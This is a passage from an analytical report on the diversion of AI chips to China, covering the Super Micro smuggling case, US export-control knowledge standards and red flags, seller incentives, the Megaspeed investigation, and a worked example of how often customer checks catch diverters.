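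The leases were a weak point. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If each chip needed only 1.5 kilowatts, as an H100 does, they would take 120 megawatts in total, and B200s use more. Few buyers have that much power under contract, and a landlord or electricity company could probably have told an independent auditor whether Company-1 did.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers in Company-1's warehouses to show to auditors and inspectors. Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025. In December, before a Commerce Department visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto boxes and replicas. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the Commerce Department officer during the inspection.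 The Justice Department describes the display as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was deceived. Inspectors who only counted boxes and read stickers could easily have been fooled, but switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas at once.

In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a director reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around the controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) that, by the prosecutors' dates, the scheme was already under way. A second internal investigation ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the scheme, though the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for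 breaking its policies. Super Micro says it was a victim.

Nobody has disclosed what first led investigators to Company-1. Epoch AI mentions that BIS had placed a hold on shipments to the company long before the indictment, so officials were probably suspicious well before the arrests on 19 March 2026. The arrests came about 29 months after the diversion allegedly began and ten months after its busiest weeks.

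Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first, and the court released Liaw on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty*. On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the March charges, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw still pleads not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

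Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme of this kind existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did, which remains to be decided at trial. Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

If the American allegations are true, the case suggests that sellers can recognise a false customer but do not always have reason to refuse one. The compliance staff identified the right customer as suspicious, and Company-1's buying was far out of proportion to its premises. But people who gained from the sales could then overrule or mislead the people responsible for stopping them. Better databases of shell companies would not have helped much, though an auditor whom the sales side could neither choose nor accompany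 might have.

### Schemes that nobody found

These cases were all discovered, so they may not be representative of diversion in general. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been discovered, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. It based the guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody can directly measure the rate for chips. If the undiscovered schemes are better run, the court records make diverters look clumsier than they are, and details such as shared offices and a made-up brand name may be more common in these cases than in diversion generally.

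Prosecutors say all three American schemes began between September and November 2023, around the time BIS tightened its rules. The tighter rules probably increased demand for diverted chips, though three cases are too few to be sure. These schemes took 18 to 29 months to surface. If one that began in mid-2025 took as long, it would surface between the end of 2026 and late 2027. Court records therefore contain little evidence of how buyers have responded to the events of 2026, including licensed H200 sales and the new rule for Southeast Asia.

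The prosecutions also over-represent schemes that operate partly in the United States. The Gatekeeper scheme failed at a New Jersey warehouse, and the $510 million in the Super Micro case covers servers assembled in America. Shipping a server from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian buyer may break the same US law without the server passing through an American warehouse that an agent could inspect. Researchers using other records have found further routes. C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asian intermediaries, and mapped the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny.

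Almost no court cases involve attempted purchases that failed. Such attempts do sometimes lead to charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. But a sales manager who is suspicious of a customer usually just declines the order, and the customer tries another seller. Without a count of those refusals, nobody can tell from the prosecutions how often sellers' checks succeed.

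## What the law requires a seller to know

A seller that refuses a suspicious order loses the profit on it, so it has a reason to refuse only if accepting would probably cost it more. Under the EAR, that depends largely on what the seller knew. The third premise, that sellers have reason to check orders and refuse suspicious ones, therefore depends on what the law counts as "knowledge" and how often BIS penalises firms that had it.

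### Knowledge and high probability

The EAR define knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does. A seller has knowledge if they are certain that a buyer will send servers to China, or if they have "an awareness of a high probability" that the buyer will. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. The wording dates from 1996. BIS proposed amending it in 2004, but it had not changed when Carlson and Huneke examined it twenty years later in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*.

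The definition gives no percentage for "high". Carlson, a consultant, and Huneke, a lawyer, look for guidance in American bribery law, which has used the same standard since 1988. In a 2011 federal appeals case, the evidence was circumstantial. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, especially in sales of state property. He also knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly, and he had put shell companies between himself and that partner. Carlson and Huneke reduce the test to the question "What did you really think was happening?" Both advise companies for a living, so they have an interest in making the risk sound large, but the parallel with bribery law is close.

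### Red flags and self-blinding

A supplement to the EAR contains BIS's advice on how a seller should act under this standard. The seller first looks for red flags, which are features of an order that suggest an improper user, use or destination. If there are none, the seller may believe what the customer says and has "no affirmative duty" to check. If there is one, the seller must ask about it and then reconsider the order. If the explanation is good, the sale can go ahead. If not, the seller should refuse the order, or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait. If the seller ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having had knowledge.

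By January 2026 the general list had 29 red flags. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offering cash for something expensive that people normally finance, a customer declining routine installation, and a freight company being named as the final destination. One of the 29, which concerns buyers partly owned by companies on the Entity List, is not in force because it belongs to the ownership rule that BIS has suspended. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended that suspension from November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

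BIS also warns sellers not to "self-blind", that is, deliberately avoid unwelcome information. A company would be self-blinding if it told its sales staff to ask customers not to mention where the goods were going. Such a policy does not protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. The warning covers only information that would reach the company "in the normal course of business", so a seller need not look for more unless there is a red flag.

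An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. Export Law Blog, discussing BIS's case against Amplifier Research, points out that the EAR do not explain when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. The uncertainty would matter in a case like Super Micro's because, if the allegations against Liaw are true, a director knew about the diversion while compliance staff were trying to stop it.

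### Red flags for AI chips

BIS published eleven further red flags in May 2025 in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The right-hand column of the table below gives a rough judgement of which honest buyers would also trigger each flag.

| Red flag | Honest buyers who might also raise it |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Nearly every AI start-up and cloud company founded since then |
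| The customer received some before that date and many more afterwards | Most large AI developers |
| The only address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use | A founder who has not yet rented an office |
| The company has almost no web presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language | New firms and firms that sell only locally |
| The seller cannot find out where the chips will go or where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters | A buyer still choosing between data centres |
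| The recipient's line of business does not normally need many AI chips | A bank that has begun to train its own models |
| The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list | Other tenants of a large office tower |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | A newly registered subsidiary |
| The buyer is in a country where the chips need a licence | Every buyer there, including those with a licence |
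| The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | A data centre still under construction |
| A cloud company cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | A cloud company that rents by the hour to anyone with a credit card |

The flags in the top two rows cover nearly every buyer in the AI industry except long-standing customers whose purchases have not grown much. A seller that took them literally would have to question almost every order, and may soon treat the questions as a formality. The more specific flags are better. They fit the Florida property company, the shared office in Colorado and the Southeast Asian firm that lacked space for its servers, although most of the alleged purchases in those cases came before BIS published the list.

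BIS added seven steps that sellers should take with new customers. They include finding out whether the company was founded after October 2022 and who owns it, and getting a signed statement of the end user and purpose. Sellers should also ask the data centre to confirm in writing that it can run the servers. BIS describes a visit by the seller or an independent auditor only as a best practice. It recommends extra scrutiny of data centres with more than 10 megawatts for such servers, enough for roughly 6,700 H100s. The $120 million order for 2,400 H100s would have needed about 3.6 megawatts, so a data centre just big enough for it would have fallen well below the threshold. But BIS chose the threshold with remote access in mind, and it is of little use for judging the risk of physical diversion.

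Most of this was advice, but the 2026 rules made part of it mandatory. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated in May that Chinese-owned buyers need a licence wherever they are, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users. In its November rule, BIS requires chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, as part of complying with the rule's new limits on remote access. Morrison Foerster explain that those limits still depend on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. If a data centre later begins to serve Chinese companies above the rule's threshold, whoever has the chips by then must get a licence.

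### Civil and criminal liability

Breaking the EAR can be a crime or a civil violation. To get a conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the act was illegal. A conviction can bring prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the seller knew anything. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater.

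A seller that ships without a required licence can face civil liability even if it did not know that one was needed. Suppose a reseller ships servers to a company in Osaka and later learns that the company's parent is in Beijing. The sale needed a licence because of the parent, so BIS can penalise the reseller even for an honest mistake. Now suppose the Osaka company is Japanese-owned, uses the servers for six months and then sells them to a customer in Shenzhen. The reseller's own sale needed no licence, so it broke the law only if it knew that the Osaka company planned to resell the servers there.

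Most known schemes fall between these two examples, because the named customer never intended to keep the goods. BIS could argue that such a shipment was bound for China from the start and needed a licence whatever the seller believed. However, CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS was reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of knowledge.

The November rule reduces this problem in the five countries it singles out. Shipping a B200 to a Malaysian company without a licence is now a violation regardless of what the seller believed about the end user. BIS can also examine the buyer before the sale. To use the exemption for American-owned buyers, the seller must still establish who owns the company.

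### Liability after a resale

Chip designers and server builders are usually even less likely to be liable, since they rarely sell to the firm that diverts the goods. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. The reseller, foreign or not, is responsible for its own sale. BIS can by itself impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller, but a criminal case may require extradition.

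If a salesperson at a reseller suspects a customer but tells nobody outside the firm, the reseller may have knowledge while the distributor and the server builder have none. Under the BIS guidance, customers should promise to follow the EAR and to require their own customers to do the same. These promises give honest resellers clear instructions, but a dishonest reseller can sign without intending to comply.

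One of the general red flags might apply more widely. It arises when the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and BIS singles out advanced computing items as goods whose seller would typically know who that is. Read broadly, the flag would require a server builder to ask questions whenever a distributor ordered AI servers for stock. But BIS gives a narrower example, chip-making equipment that a supplier would normally customise or install for a particular factory. An eight-chip server is a fairly standard product, so a builder could reasonably argue that the flag does not cover it.

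Manufacturers also cite resale as a defence in private lawsuits. Ukrainians injured in Russian air strikes have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas, arguing that the companies allowed components to reach the wrong hands. The companies replied that they had not made the sales themselves (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The claim is under Texas law, not the EAR, so if it succeeded, manufacturers would have a reason to care about resale even if BIS never penalised them.

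### Three invented orders

Suppose that a reseller receives three orders from countries where the chips need no licence.

A Dutch university bought four A100 servers in 2021 and now orders four H200 servers to replace them. It gives the address of its own machine room, and the person who signs the form is in the staff directory. There is no red flag, so the reseller can accept the form and ship. If someone at the university secretly sells the servers to a broker a year later, the reseller has done nothing wrong.

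A Japanese animation studio founded in 2019 orders twelve H200 servers. It has never bought AI chips before, and it gives a freight company's warehouse as the final address. Both facts are weak red flags, because animation studios have only recently begun to use AI much and the warehouse may be where the studio's installer collects equipment. The reseller still has to ask about them. The studio names its data centre, whose manager confirms that the studio has rented racks there with 150 kilowatts of power, slightly more than the servers need. That explains the purchase and the warehouse address, so the reseller can ship. If the studio had refused to name the data centre and the reseller had shipped anyway, BIS could later argue that the reseller knew about any violation.

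The EAR are less clear about how much the reseller must ask. They do not specify whether one telephone call is enough or whether somebody should visit. Huneke said the high-probability standard "isn't scientific" and that companies should be ready to defend their checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025).

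The last order comes from a company registered in Dublin four months ago. It wants 200 servers, offers to pay the full $80 million in advance, declines installation and has not chosen a data centre. The reseller has at least four red flags and no explanation for any of them. The buyer might be a well-funded start-up in a hurry, since investors do give new AI companies that much money, but the reseller must get convincing answers, refuse the order or take the facts to BIS. If it ships the servers and they reach China, BIS would have a strong civil case that the reseller knew. Prosecutors would need more evidence, such as a message in which a manager called the company a front.

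The outcome changes if the Dublin company buys from a less careful reseller. That reseller orders through a distributor, which adds the 200 servers to its regular stock order. The server builder then sees a customer of twenty years with an excellent payment record. With no obvious red flag, it has little reason to fear a penalty.

### Do the rules reward ignorance?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist argue in the CNAS report that the law encourages companies to do only the minimum checking needed to avoid legal trouble. Only a wilful violation is a crime, and BIS seldom uses its power to penalise companies that did not know. A thorough check costs money and may turn up a red flag. The company must then ask more questions and may lose the sale, whereas a company that did the minimum can ship. On this view, Nvidia has the money and market position to find out much more about where its chips end up,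 and its ignorance about many of them is a predictable result of the rules.

The ban on self-blinding is only a partial answer to this argument, because a company can stay ignorant without blocking any information. It can sell through distributors and not ask them for the names of end users.

CNAS quotes a December 2024 recommendation from the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that BIS charge a company with a "knowing" violation when the company fails to investigate red flags properly and a violation follows. This would not need a new law, since the definition of knowledge already covers conscious disregard of facts. It would increase the legal risk of a careless check for the reseller in the Dublin example, but would do little about the server builder, which received no red flags. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research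 institute, wants Congress to pass stronger due diligence laws. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) cites the Super Micro case as a clear failure of self-policing.

Suppose a seller makes a 10% profit on an order and the penalty for a diverted order is the civil maximum, twice the order's value. Accepting a doubtful order is then profitable on average only if the chance of a penalty is below 5%. On an $80 million order, the seller would risk a $160 million penalty to earn $8 million. The maximum is therefore high enough to deter a large company if it thinks a penalty is at all likely.

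A small reseller, by contrast, cannot lose more than it has. If it owns assets worth $5 million and would make $4 million on the same order, the order is profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty is above 80%. Raising the maximum penalty would not change this. Its owners might still fear prison, but only if prosecutors could prove that the violation was wilful.

### Reasons to refuse anyway

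Grunewald and Fist treat the legal penalty as the main thing a company has to lose, but a chip company may worry more about losing whole markets. If too many of its products reach China, the government can tighten the rules for everyone, as BIS did for the five countries in November 2026. Nvidia has a strong reason to prevent this, since it sells most of the chips in question. A reseller with 1% of the market has less reason, because its own care would barely affect what the government does, and it would face new restrictions along with its more careless competitors. BIS can also take away a single company's right to export, which threatens a small firm more directly.

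High demand should also help, because a company that can sell every server it receives can refuse a doubtful buyer and sell the same servers to somebody else. In the calculation above, the gain from accepting the order would then fall from $8 million to almost nothing, and even a tiny chance of a penalty would justify refusal.

At least one seller did refuse a large order. In October 2023, according to prosecutors, a group that planned to use false buyers in Thailand ordered 750 servers for $170 million. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for China. The deal failed because of a company's compliance controls, Gerut reports. The group then tried to buy 500 more servers, and that deal failed too. BIS had not yet published its red flags for AI chips, so the company relied on the general list or its own judgement. The defendants evidently thought hard about how to fool compliance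 staff, which would have been unnecessary if sellers never checked.

The Super Micro case suggests that strong demand does not always remove the temptation to sell to a false customer. If prosecutors are right, insiders courted one when demand for AI servers was very high. The company might have sold many of those servers to other buyers, but the salespeople involved would not necessarily have earned as much, so a shortage reduces the company's temptation more than it reduces an employee's.

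Nvidia's public statements are of limited help. According to FDD, before the arrests the company dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and claimed there was no evidence of diversion. By May 2026, it was telling Gerut that its own due diligence had led to prosecutions. Both statements could be sincere, but a company may find no evidence of diversion because it checks very little.

### Penalties on companies

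In the year to May 2026, the government imposed nearly $420 million in penalties on companies for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China, according to Gerut. At least four-fifths of that came from two cases, neither of which involved a distributor or reseller.

- **Applied Materials**, which makes chip-making equipment, received a $252 million penalty in February 2026 for shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty is exactly twice the value of the goods, the most that the law allows.
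- **Cadence Design Systems**, which makes software for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million, with further sums to the Justice Department. It admitted that its employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university whose supercomputers, US officials believe, support nuclear weapons work.

In 2023, Seagate had already agreed to pay $300 million, more than either of these penalties, for selling hard drives to Huawei, which was on the Entity List.

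These cases show that BIS will heavily penalise large, respectable companies, which is some evidence against the idea that such companies have nothing to fear. They are weaker evidence about customer checks. In all three, the company supplied the buyer directly or through its own subsidiary or staff. None of the companies was deceived about who its customer was or ignored warning signs about a reseller. Seagate knew that its customer was Huawei, so better checks would have revealed nothing new.

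In none of the cases Gerut describes did BIS penalise an electronics distributor or reseller for poor checks alone. Such a case may exist, since small settlements get little press coverage. But a penalty that few people in the trade have heard of would do little to change how they behave.

BIS has signalled that this will change. In the spring of 2025, one of its officials told companies to expect larger penalties where red flags were present or checks were inadequate, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say* (2025). That July, BIS emphasised the full definition of knowledge when it penalised the semiconductor company Alpha and Omega. Export Compliance Daily reported Huneke's prediction that the next case might rest on high probability. Lawyers had already been expecting such a case, because BIS had quoted the same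 definition in an enforcement action in August 2024, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*. Meanwhile, government training for exporters has slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. That is likely to hurt small resellers most, because they are less able to pay lawyers to advise them on how much checking is enough.

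The third premise is therefore strongest for a large company dealing with its own direct customers, because it has a lot to lose and can usually find another buyer. The premise is weak for a small reseller with few assets, and for a server builder whose products pass through two other firms before they reach the buyer. A published penalty against a distributor that ignored obvious red flags would probably strengthen the premise more than another list of flags. Making the server builder care about resale would require a different measure, such as a duty to identify the end user even when nothing looks wrong.

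## What customer checks can and cannot reveal

A duty to identify the end user would help only if sellers could tell who will end up with the goods. Customer checks are good at exposing a company that barely exists or has no plausible use for AI servers. They are much worse at exposing a real company that plans to pass the servers on, because all its papers may be genuine on the day of the sale.

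### A thorough check, step by step

Chip exporters now check buyers mostly by collecting documents, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The exporter asks for the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and accounts, and sometimes compares the answers with a local business registry. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to require more in high-risk cases.

Suppose a cloud company in Warsaw orders 100 servers, each with eight H200s, for about $35 million. The seller first checks that the company exists. It finds the company's registration number in the Polish registry, notes the directors and main shareholders, and searches the US government's lists of restricted parties for all of them. Besides the Entity List, these include the Treasury's sanctions lists and BIS's lists of military end users, people barred from taking part in exports, and foreign companies whose legitimacy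 BIS could not confirm. Software can do the search in minutes. But a company founded last month won't be on any of the lists, and a listed company may trade under another name.

Next the seller traces the company's ownership to a person or a well-known parent company. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen help by gathering corporate filings from many countries. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with old or incomplete data can miss an owner who hides behind a complex structure. Even better data can miss an owner whose friend or employee holds the shares for them under a private agreement that appears in no registry.

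The seller then compares the order with the buyer's business. If the Warsaw company earned $3 million last year, the seller should ask who is paying the $35 million and who will rent the computing power. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this comparison "low", because a buyer with moderate resources can set up or acquire a front company whose business would justify the order. A cloud company is an obvious choice, since it buys chips for others to use. They rate the enhanced customer check "medium". Both ratings are their judgement and do not come from tests.

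The data centre is harder to fake. The Warsaw order needs about 1.2 megawatts, so the seller asks for the lease and the power contract. It then calls the landlord on a number it found itself, because a buyer can forge a lease, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. An honest landlord can confirm that the buyer has rented enough space and power, but not that the servers will stay there.

Finally, the seller has the buyer promise in the contract not to resell or move the servers without permission, to keep records of their serial numbers and to let the seller inspect them. A dishonest buyer will sign anyway, so these terms reveal nothing when the contract is signed. They become useful when the seller later asks to see the servers and the buyer has to agree or make an excuse.

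### Firms owned by listed companies

Ownership can also determine whether a sale needs a licence. An Entity List entry normally covers only the company it names, so a listed company could order through a subsidiary. The September 2025 ownership rule, which BIS calls the Affiliates Rule, would extend the licence requirement to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, counting all their direct and indirect stakes together. If one listed company owned 30% of the Warsaw firm and another owned 20%, sales to the firm would need a licence even though neither owner controlled it. If the only listed owner held 49%, the rule would not apply, though the seller would still have a reason to ask questions.

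The rule has been suspended since November 2025, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the US-China trade truce. The rule's return may therefore depend more on trade talks than on what BIS learns about diversion.

The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because sellers already need a licence to supply them to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere. It leaves a gap when the listed owner is not Chinese. For example, if BIS lists a cloud company in Singapore, and the company then sets up a subsidiary in Warsaw, sellers do not need a licence to supply the subsidiary merely because of its owner while the rule is suspended. There may also be a gap for joint ventures in which a listed Chinese company holds half the shares but is not clearly the ultimate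 parent.

The Affiliates Rule would also make checks more demanding for honest sellers. A seller can currently search for a customer's name on a list, but under the rule it would need to know how much of the customer each listed owner holds, directly or through other companies. A listed company could reduce its stake to 49% on paper to avoid the rule.

### Four chipmakers and their distributors

Much of the best evidence about how sellers check customers in practice comes from ordinary chips. For *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent a year examining how AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments tried to keep their parts out of Russian weapons. The staff reviewed thousands of pages of records and concluded that all four companies could have found suspicious buyers sooner.

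In June 2023 the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, published a report based on customs data. Several banks contacted the institute to ask whether the data could help them find suspicious payments, but no chipmaker contacted it. In early 2024 BIS gave each of the four companies some similar data and asked it to look for matches among its customers and its distributors' customers. All four found buyers who might be supplying Russia, and took steps to end those sales. AMD later ran a special search in its risk-analysis software and found another 11 suspicious buyers, whom it reported to BIS.

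Texas Instruments checked its customers against government lists and its own list of blocked buyers. It used more powerful software only for some of the possible matches that this search produced. Customers who ordered on its website did not have to name an end user. When BIS asked about a person who appeared to be buying for Russia, the company could supply only the standard online certification, in which the customer ticked a box to confirm that the buyer and the use were not military.

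Most diverted parts had passed through a distributor, and the companies knew less about these sales. The table below shows how each company supervised its distributors and how it responded to Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that examines weapons recovered in Ukraine and asks manufacturers where they sent the parts.

| Company | Audits of distributors' export controls, as of September 2024 | Answers about parts found in Russian weapons |
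|---|---|---|
| AMD | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year | Took three to four months; named the distributor and, where known, the end user |
| Analog Devices | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year; planned to cover all of them annually | Had not engaged with 20 requests by March 2024 |
| Intel | No routine audits | Answered 31 requests, most of them after six months or more |
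| Texas Instruments | No routine audits, and none since the invasion | Received more than 100 requests and had sent no findings by July 2024 |

In July 2023 somebody sent Texas Instruments photographs of boxes from a customer of its largest distributor that were supposedly going to Russia. Texas Instruments and the distributor both investigated and blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments never audited the distributor to find out how the customer had passed its checks. An AMD official told the subcommittee that distributor audits were "not difficult" and followed a script.

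An internal review at Analog Devices identified sales through brokers and third-party websites as a particular risk, so the company stopped those sales and set up a team to look for suspicious patterns in its distributors' sales. The team blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 financial year. Some of those buyers may have been honest, but the figure suggests that companies can find many doubtful orders if they look for them.

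The companies' own sales totals also included a warning sign that checks on single customers could easily miss. Together, the four shipped more than 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, presumably from a very small base, and nearly 12 times as many to Armenia. Such a sudden rise in sales to a whole country is much harder to explain than orders from one Kazakh electronics firm with a real office, which might pass every step of a customer check.

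Texas Instruments said that any shipments of its chips to Russia were unauthorised and that it acted when it found evidence of diversion, according to Fortune (2024). That policy does little if the company doesn't look for evidence. The subcommittee's staff chose companies whose parts had repeatedly turned up in Russian weapons and did not measure whether those with better audits had fewer parts diverted. Their findings are strong evidence that sellers neglected available information, but weaker evidence of how much diversion good checks would have prevented.

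Sellers of AI servers have less excuse for such neglect, because they have fewer and larger orders to examine. In November 2023 AMD, which also sells AI chips, decided to audit whether all its distributors were really supplying the customers they named. Such an audit would be even more useful for AI chips, since one false or careless answer from a distributor could cover enough servers to fill a data centre.

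### A refused order and an accepted customer

The failed order for 750 servers, supposedly for Thai buyers, is the clearest public example of a successful check. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send the servers to China. Lucas (2026) reports in *‘Do Not Mention China’* that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro alerted law enforcement. The charges were unproven when Lucas wrote.

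In a June 2023 message, Kelly wrote that the sellers "just need more details about your company, customers, revenue". English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. The group therefore had false answers ready for the identity and line-of-business steps, yet the purchase had apparently failed by February 2024. Lucas does not report which answer exposed the buyers. The size of the order probably helped expose them, because unfamiliar buyers who want $170 million of servers attract more attention than a customer who wants ten servers.

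Nvidia told Lucas that the case showed its "due diligence process works well". The process did work on this order, and the companies deserve credit for going to the authorities instead of quietly declining the sale. But the case offers little evidence of how well the process works against better-prepared buyers. Prosecutors allege that in the same period, a co-founder of Super Micro was helping another false customer get past the company's compliance staff.

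Megaspeed was a more difficult customer to judge. It is a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, and a cloud company has an obvious reason to want them. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this sequence of events:

- **2024:** Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into possible export violations.
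- **May 2025:** Its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- **Afterwards:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. American and Singaporean investigations were continuing on 24 November, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), and prosecutors had announced no charge against Megaspeed by early December. The company maintains that it conducted "lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US blacklists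 S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. He said Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's servers and got the impression that the company "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped sales to Megaspeed, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

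If that account is complete, a customer's reluctance during an inspection ended the sales, after its earlier orders had gone through. This is a good argument for inspection terms in contracts. But Commerce had been investigating since 2024 and had asked Nvidia for records only a month before the sales stopped, so the government's interest may have prompted Nvidia's. The Associated Press also said Teter's testimony contradicted Huang's, which came a day later.

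The government's role is also disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce investigation had stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. A week later, the two departments said in their joint statement that they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not address the lawyer's role.

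Customer checks look for a buyer's links to China but seldom for its links to the seller's own managers. A compliance officer who doesn't know about a personal relationship between a manager and a buyer cannot guard against its influence.

At the hearing, Huang conceded that computers containing Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally. He attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", whose purchases Nvidia can see little of. That describes many reseller cases well, but Nvidia knew who Megaspeed was and had inspected its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes a more careful defence from Huang, that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so, which could be true even if Nvidia had sincerely misjudged a customer.

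Megaspeed was already operating a business, whereas the people behind the Thai order had to invent one. Even after inspecting Megaspeed's data centres, Nvidia could not tell whether the company had diverted chips. If investigators eventually prove that it did, Nvidia will have failed to catch one of the largest customers it could have caught. If it did not, Nvidia and BIS have cut off an honest company. A reseller with fewer staff would be unlikely to do better than Nvidia at telling the difference.

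### A thousand buyers

An example with invented figures shows how much a good check can achieve, though nobody knows the true figures. Suppose that 1,000 companies each try to buy AI servers and that 20 of them intend to divert the goods. The check catches 80% of these diverters but also wrongly flags 10% of honest buyers. If sellers refuse every flagged buyer, they turn away 16 diverters and 98 honest buyers, and four diverters pass the check.

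| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverters | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest buyers | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged buyers are diverters, which is one reason a compliance officer may come to regard most warnings as false alarms. But the check also reduces the share of diverters among accepted buyers from 2% to less than 0.5%. This would be very useful if every company had only one chance to buy.

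A rejected diverter can register a new company and try again. If each check is independent, the chance of failing three times is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. About ten of the original 20 diverters, instead of four, would therefore obtain servers within three tries. Within five tries, 67% would succeed.

The most important assumption is that a refused diverter can try again without being recognised. To let only 20% of diverters through over three tries, a check would have to catch about 93% of them each time. An 80% check would achieve the same result if sellers recognised everyone they had already refused. Having more diverters among the 1,000 buyers would change the share of flagged companies that were honest, but not the share of diverters who got through.

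The 49% figure assumes that the checks are independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. If a diverter fails a check because of something hard to change, such as having no data centre, it will probably fail the next one too, and the true figure is below 49%. If it learns from each refusal, later checks become weaker and the true figure is higher. The table below compares some possibilities.

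| What happens on the second and third tries | Diverters who get through within three tries |
|---|---|
| Each seller starts afresh and catches 80% | 49% |
| Diverters learn, so sellers catch 60% and then 40% | 81% |
| Sellers recognise half of returning diverters and check the rest | 35% |
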